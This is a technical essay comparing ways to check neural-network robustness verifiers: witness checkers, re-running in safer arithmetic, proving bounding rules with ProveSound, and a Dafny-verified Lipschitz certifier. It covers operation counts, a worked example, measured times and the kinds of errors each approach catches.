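Interval bound propagation uses each weight once for a lower limit and once for an upper limit, which makes 2·L·n² multiplications.

A backward pass for a neuron in layer k starts from the row of n weights leading into it and multiplies that row by the weight matrices of the k - 1 earlier layers. Each matrix takes n² multiplications, so a pass from the output through all L matrices takes about L·n².

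Full CROWN needs two passes for each hidden neuron, so layer k takes 2·(k - 1)·n³ multiplications. Adding up the layers gives

2·n³·(0 + 1 + … + (L - 1)) = L·(L - 1)·n³,

which is of order L²·n³. For six layers of 1,024 neurons, the intermediate bounds take 32 billion multiplications and the final pass takes 6.3 million. The checker's cost therefore depends mostly on how it confirms the intermediate bounds.

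For plain CROWN, the checker repeats the verifier's bound computation in safer arithmetic. The witness can save work only by identifying neurons for which interval bounds are good enough.

When the verifier optimises slopes, checking takes less computation than re-running. At each optimisation step, LeCates and Wu's program Luna repeats the full backward analysis and then computes a gradient. Because the weights are constants, the gradient needs roughly one more matrix product for each product in the analysis. T steps therefore take about 2·T times as many multiplications as the single analysis the checker runs.

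This saving disappears if the verifier optimises only the final pass. With T = 100, the optimisation steps take 1.3 billion multiplications on the large network, while the intermediate bounds take 32 billion, which the checker has to repeat.

In branch and bound, a binary tree with m leaves has m - 1 inner nodes. The verifier has bounded all 2·m - 1 nodes, but the checker needs to bound only the leaves. By Gokavarapu's splitting rule, closing all the children also closes their parent. The checker also skips the optimisation steps at each node and any trial bounds the verifier computed to choose a split. (Marabou's inner nodes can contain lemmas, which its checker does have to confirm.)

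For a linear program, the checker computes the single product λᵀA instead of running the solver's many iterations. The only nonzero entries of A are the L·n² weights and a few entries per neuron, so the product takes about as many multiplications as one backward pass. If the verifier also solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron, checking all their dual solutions again takes L·(L - 1)·n³ multiplications.

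| Method | Verifier | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Full CROWN | L·(L - 1)·n³ | the same |
| T steps on all slopes, including those for intermediate bounds | 2·T·L·(L - 1)·n³ | L·(L - 1)·n³ |
| Tree with m leaves, T steps per node, intermediate bounds already known | 2·T·(2·m - 1)·L·n² | m·L·n² |
| One linear program, intermediate bounds already known | many iterations | L·n² |

### A worked example

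Suppose a verifier runs on the network with six layers of 1,024 neurons and takes 100 steps to optimise all the slopes at the root. It then splits until the tree has 230 leaves, the mean number for α,β-CROWN in Duong and colleagues' experiment. At each of the other 458 nodes it takes 20 steps and reuses the root's intermediate bounds.

| Part | Verifier's multiplications | Checker's multiplications |
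|---|---|---|
| Root | 6.4 trillion | 32 billion |
| Rest of the tree | 115 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Total | 6.6 trillion | 34 billion |

The checker needs almost 200 times fewer multiplications than the verifier, mostly because it doesn't repeat the optimisation at the root. If the verifier had used plain CROWN for the intermediate bounds, it would have needed about 149 billion multiplications, only 4.4 times as many as the checker.

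The times look quite different, because the verifier can use fast 32-bit arithmetic on a GPU. The speeds in this table are round guesses:

| Program | Multiplications per second | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, binary32 on a GPU | 5 trillion | 1.3 s |
| Checker, binary64 on a CPU, two matrix products with an error bound | 100 billion | 0.7 s |
| Checker, binary64 on a CPU, simple interval code | 500 million | 67 s |
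| Checker, exact fractions | 10 million | 56 min |

The factor of 200 barely offsets the slowdown from moving to binary64 on a CPU, and checking with exact fractions takes far longer than the original run.

Moving the checker to a GPU would help, but would add GPU code to the trusted computing base. TorchLean can already run on a GPU, and George and colleagues describe its GPU routines as interfaces to outside code that Lean hasn't verified.

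### Storing and reading the witness

The example's witness holds the 31 million slopes counted earlier (126 megabytes) and another 1.4 million for the leaves. The checker does about 1,000 multiplications for each slope it reads, so reading the witness from a binary file on a fast disk should take less time than the arithmetic.

A text format such as JSON could reverse this. At ten characters per number, the file would be over 300 megabytes. A parser that handled 50 megabytes a second would need six seconds, while the fastest checker in the table needs 0.7 seconds for all its arithmetic.

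Marabou's proofs contain many more numbers relative to the work they save. For an ACAS Xu network, each vector in the proof has 605 entries, and checking it takes roughly 15,000 multiplications, or about 25 per entry. Isac and colleagues call such proofs "extremely large". Before minimisation, their ACAS Xu proofs averaged 302,021 vectors, so checking one took about 4.5 billion multiplications, more than 1,000 times as many as full CROWN needs on the same network.

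The measured times fit this estimate. At 66 seconds per proof, the checker did about 70 million multiplications a second, which is plausible for code that skips zeros. Minimisation also reduced the checking time roughly in proportion to the number of vectors.

Producing the witness also takes time. In the 2022 experiment, which ran Marabou with some of its features switched off, it added 5.7% to the running time. It doubled exact SCIP's solving time on the easy collection.

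### Measured times

The next table also includes two programs that don't check witnesses. The Lipschitz certifier by Tobler and colleagues is itself proved correct. ProveSound, presented in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025), proves that a verifier's bounding rules are correct.

| System and task | Measured by | Hardware and arithmetic | Time to find the answer | Time to check it |
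|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's checker, ACAS Xu | Isac and colleagues | CPU, floating point | solving time | probably about a third of solving time |
| Imandra checker, coav proofs | Desmartin and colleagues | CPU, exact | 5.40 s | 24.64 s |
| APTPchecker, 54 problems solved by Marabou | Duong and colleagues | CPU, floating point | not compared | 38 s at most |
| TorchLean with imported slopes, 30 MNIST properties | George and colleagues | CPU, binary64 | 8.39 s | 14.21 s |
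| Exact SCIP, 57 mixed-integer problems | Eifler and Gleixner | CPU, exact | 65.6 s | 0.9 s |
| GPUPoly, ordinary MNIST network | Müller and colleagues | V100 GPU, outward rounding | 9.06 ms | no separate check |
| PyRAT, ACAS Xu | Lemesle and colleagues | CPU, outward rounding | 15.7 s per property | no separate check |
| Lipschitz certifier, MNIST | Tobler and colleagues | Apple M1 Pro laptop, exact | 17 min, once per network | 8 ms per output |
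| ProveSound, CROWN's rules for ReLUs and weighted sums | Singh and colleagues | Intel i9 CPU with 64 GB, exact | no answers to find | 1.5 s and 890 s, once per rule |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because the networks, properties and machines differ. The two times in each of the Marabou, Imandra and SCIP rows are comparable, because both cover the same problems. TorchLean's two times are less comparable, because Lean proved fewer than half as many properties as the external tool.

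Checkers can also reasonably be compared with each other in two cases. On the coav proofs, Marabou's C++ checker took 0.003 seconds on average, and Imandra took 24.64 seconds. On the 54 problems that Marabou had solved, the slowest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's checker and 38 seconds with APTPchecker.

The C++ checker confirmed the proofs about 1,800 times faster than Marabou found them, which is consistent with the large saving expected from the operation counts. Imandra took longer to check the same proofs than Marabou took to find them, because it uses exact arithmetic and slow data structures. SCIP's certificates suggest that exact checking can be fast, although those problems aren't neural networks.

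### Running the verifier again in safer arithmetic

A user can rerun the whole search with outward rounding instead of asking for a witness. For plain CROWN, this takes the same computation as checking. In the worked example, the user would repeat the 6.6 trillion multiplications with intervals, which more than doubles the work per step. On a GPU, that might take only a few seconds, less time than a simple interval checker would take on a CPU.

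GPUPoly and PyRAT already work this way, and the method needs no export format.

Re-running a verifier with the same code repeats the same bugs. A verifier that skips one leaf of a tree will probably skip it again, even if it rounds carefully.

A different implementation of the same method is a better test than re-running the same verifier. Luna, for example, reimplements auto_LiRPA's analysis in C++. LeCates and Wu acknowledge that Luna's guarantees hold only up to floating-point rounding, so agreement between the two programs is evidence against coding errors but little evidence against rounding errors. A new implementation with outward rounding would test for both, but someone would have to write and maintain a second verifier.

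### Proving the bounding rules once

ProveSound works on descriptions of verifiers rather than their code. A user writes the bounding rules in ConstraintFlow, a small language in which the whole DeepPoly method takes 20 lines. Gagandeep Singh, who introduced DeepPoly, helped develop ProveSound.

For each rule, ProveSound asks Z3, an SMT solver, whether correct bounds on the earlier neurons can ever lead to a wrong bound on the next one. For the slanted line of an unstable ReLU, Z3 looks for numbers l, u and s that satisfy

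- l < 0 < u and l ≤ s ≤ u, and
- max(0, s) > u·(s - l)/(u - l).

No such numbers exist, so the line is correct for every unstable neuron in every network.

A weighted sum is harder because it can have any number of terms. ProveSound therefore proves the rule up to a chosen layer width, with no limit on the number of layers. The 890 seconds in the table are for a width of 2,048, and the experiments went up to 8,192. The backward pass is a loop, so the user supplies an invariant, such as "the current expression never exceeds the neuron's value". ProveSound checks that the invariant holds at the start and that each substitution preserves it.

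Singh and colleagues confirmed rules from seven existing methods, including intervals and CROWN. They also inserted random bugs to test whether ProveSound detects errors. It found one in CROWN's ReLU rule in 0.07 seconds, one in the weighted-sum rule in 10 seconds, and one in the rule for max-pooling, which takes the largest of several neurons, in 23 minutes.

They also proved a ReLU rule whose lower line may have any slope between 0 and 1. A checker relies on this rule to accept optimised slopes regardless of how they were computed.

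Such proofs are useful because developers keep changing the published methods. For example, one variant that Singh and colleagues checked stops the backward pass after two layers to save time, which the original pen-and-paper proof doesn't cover.

The proof covers the rule but not the program that implements it. A program with a correct ReLU rule can still lose a path in a network with skip connections, for example, or count a constant twice. Singh and colleagues considered verifying libraries such as auto_LiRPA directly but judged the existing tools unsuitable for this, partly because the mathematics is mixed with so much other code.

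The proof also doesn't cover rounding, because Z3 works with real numbers. When a neuron's lower and upper limits, l and u, are both exactly 0, the printed DeepPoly rule applies the formula u/(u - l), which is 0/0. A floating-point program would get "not a number" and might mishandle the comparison that follows. The endpoint test for a supplied line avoids this division.

ProveSound's experiments leave out tanh and sigmoid, for which soundness may be undecidable. They also don't cover the branch tree, so a missing leaf would go unnoticed.

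### Verifying a simpler certifier

Tobler and colleagues avoid the gap between rule and program by proving the program itself correct. This is feasible because their certifier is much simpler than α,β-CROWN. The certifier only has to compare the winning class's lead with the most that the permitted input change could reduce that lead.

The same method bounds the running example. The first layer and the output layer each stretch a vector by a factor of at most √2, and the ReLUs can't increase distances, so the output changes by at most 2 per unit of distance in the input. At the centre of the square y is 0, and the farthest points, the corners, are √2 away. Therefore y ≤ 2·√2, or about 2.83, which is tighter than CROWN's bound of 3.

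On a smaller region, the certifier can do worse than CROWN. For x1 in [0.5, 1], y is 1.5 at the centre and the farthest corner is about 1.03 away, so the certifier gives only y ≤ 3.56. CROWN gives y ≤ 2.4 because it can use the tighter limits on each neuron, while the certifier uses the same rate everywhere.

Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the earlier, unverified certifier on which they based theirs:

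- Its calculation of a layer's stretching factor added 10⁻⁹ to a length to avoid dividing by zero. With small weights, this made the factor far too low.
- When two classes tied for first place, the code left both out of the comparison. An output with equal scores for every class therefore counted as robust at any distance.
- With weights around 10⁻³⁸, rounding turned the rate of change into 0, so the certifier accepted everything.

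To exploit the first flaw, they repeatedly halved the weights of one layer in an MNIST network and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's answers essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the test images were both correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58, but they found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

The unverified method also had a mathematical problem because it approaches the stretching factor from below and may stop too early. Running it in safer arithmetic would fix only the third flaw. Proving its rules correct could expose the mathematical problem but would miss the error with ties if the written rule was right. Proving the code correct in Dafny rules out all these flaws, assuming that Dafny is correct and that the proof's axioms, a few standard facts about vectors and matrices, are true.

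The verified program gives a stronger guarantee and was almost as precise as the unverified one. On MNIST, it certified 95.74% of images at a distance of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified program, and attacks showed that at most 97.46% were robust. On CIFAR-10, it certified 0.30 percentage points less, but computing the rates took 19 hours.

The certifier's main restriction is that it supports only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Tobler and colleagues also trained theirs specially to have low rates of change. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 57.7% of images correctly, about 30 percentage points below the most advanced networks trained for this kind of certificate. The certifier also can't prove general properties such as the ACAS Xu "clear of conflict" rule, so for most uses it doesn't replace a verifier.

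### Which errors each approach catches

The table assumes a checker that derives every limit itself and a second run that uses the same code as the first.

| Error | Witness and checker | Second run with outward rounding | Proved bounding rules | Verified Lipschitz certifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding makes a verifier's limit too low | caught | caught | missed | can't occur |
| The verifier uses a wrong formula for a line | caught | missed | caught | can't occur |
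| The verifier's code loses a path or a leaf | caught | missed | missed | can't occur |
| The checker itself uses a wrong formula | missed | no checker | caught, if someone submits the checker's rule | no checker |
| The file contains the wrong weights | missed | missed | missed | missed |

A checker catches the widest range of errors in existing verifiers, but only in the runs that someone checks. ProveSound can find a wrong formula before any run, even if the error matters only for unusual limits. It is also the only approach here that could catch an error shared by the verifier and the checker, which is a real possibility if the same group writes both from the same paper.

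Proving the checker's code correct would close that gap too. Tobler and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. By that rule, verifying an 800-line program like APTPchecker would take about as much effort as writing 8,000 lines, before counting Gurobi, and verifying the 20,000 lines of α,β-CROWN would take about as much as writing 200,000.
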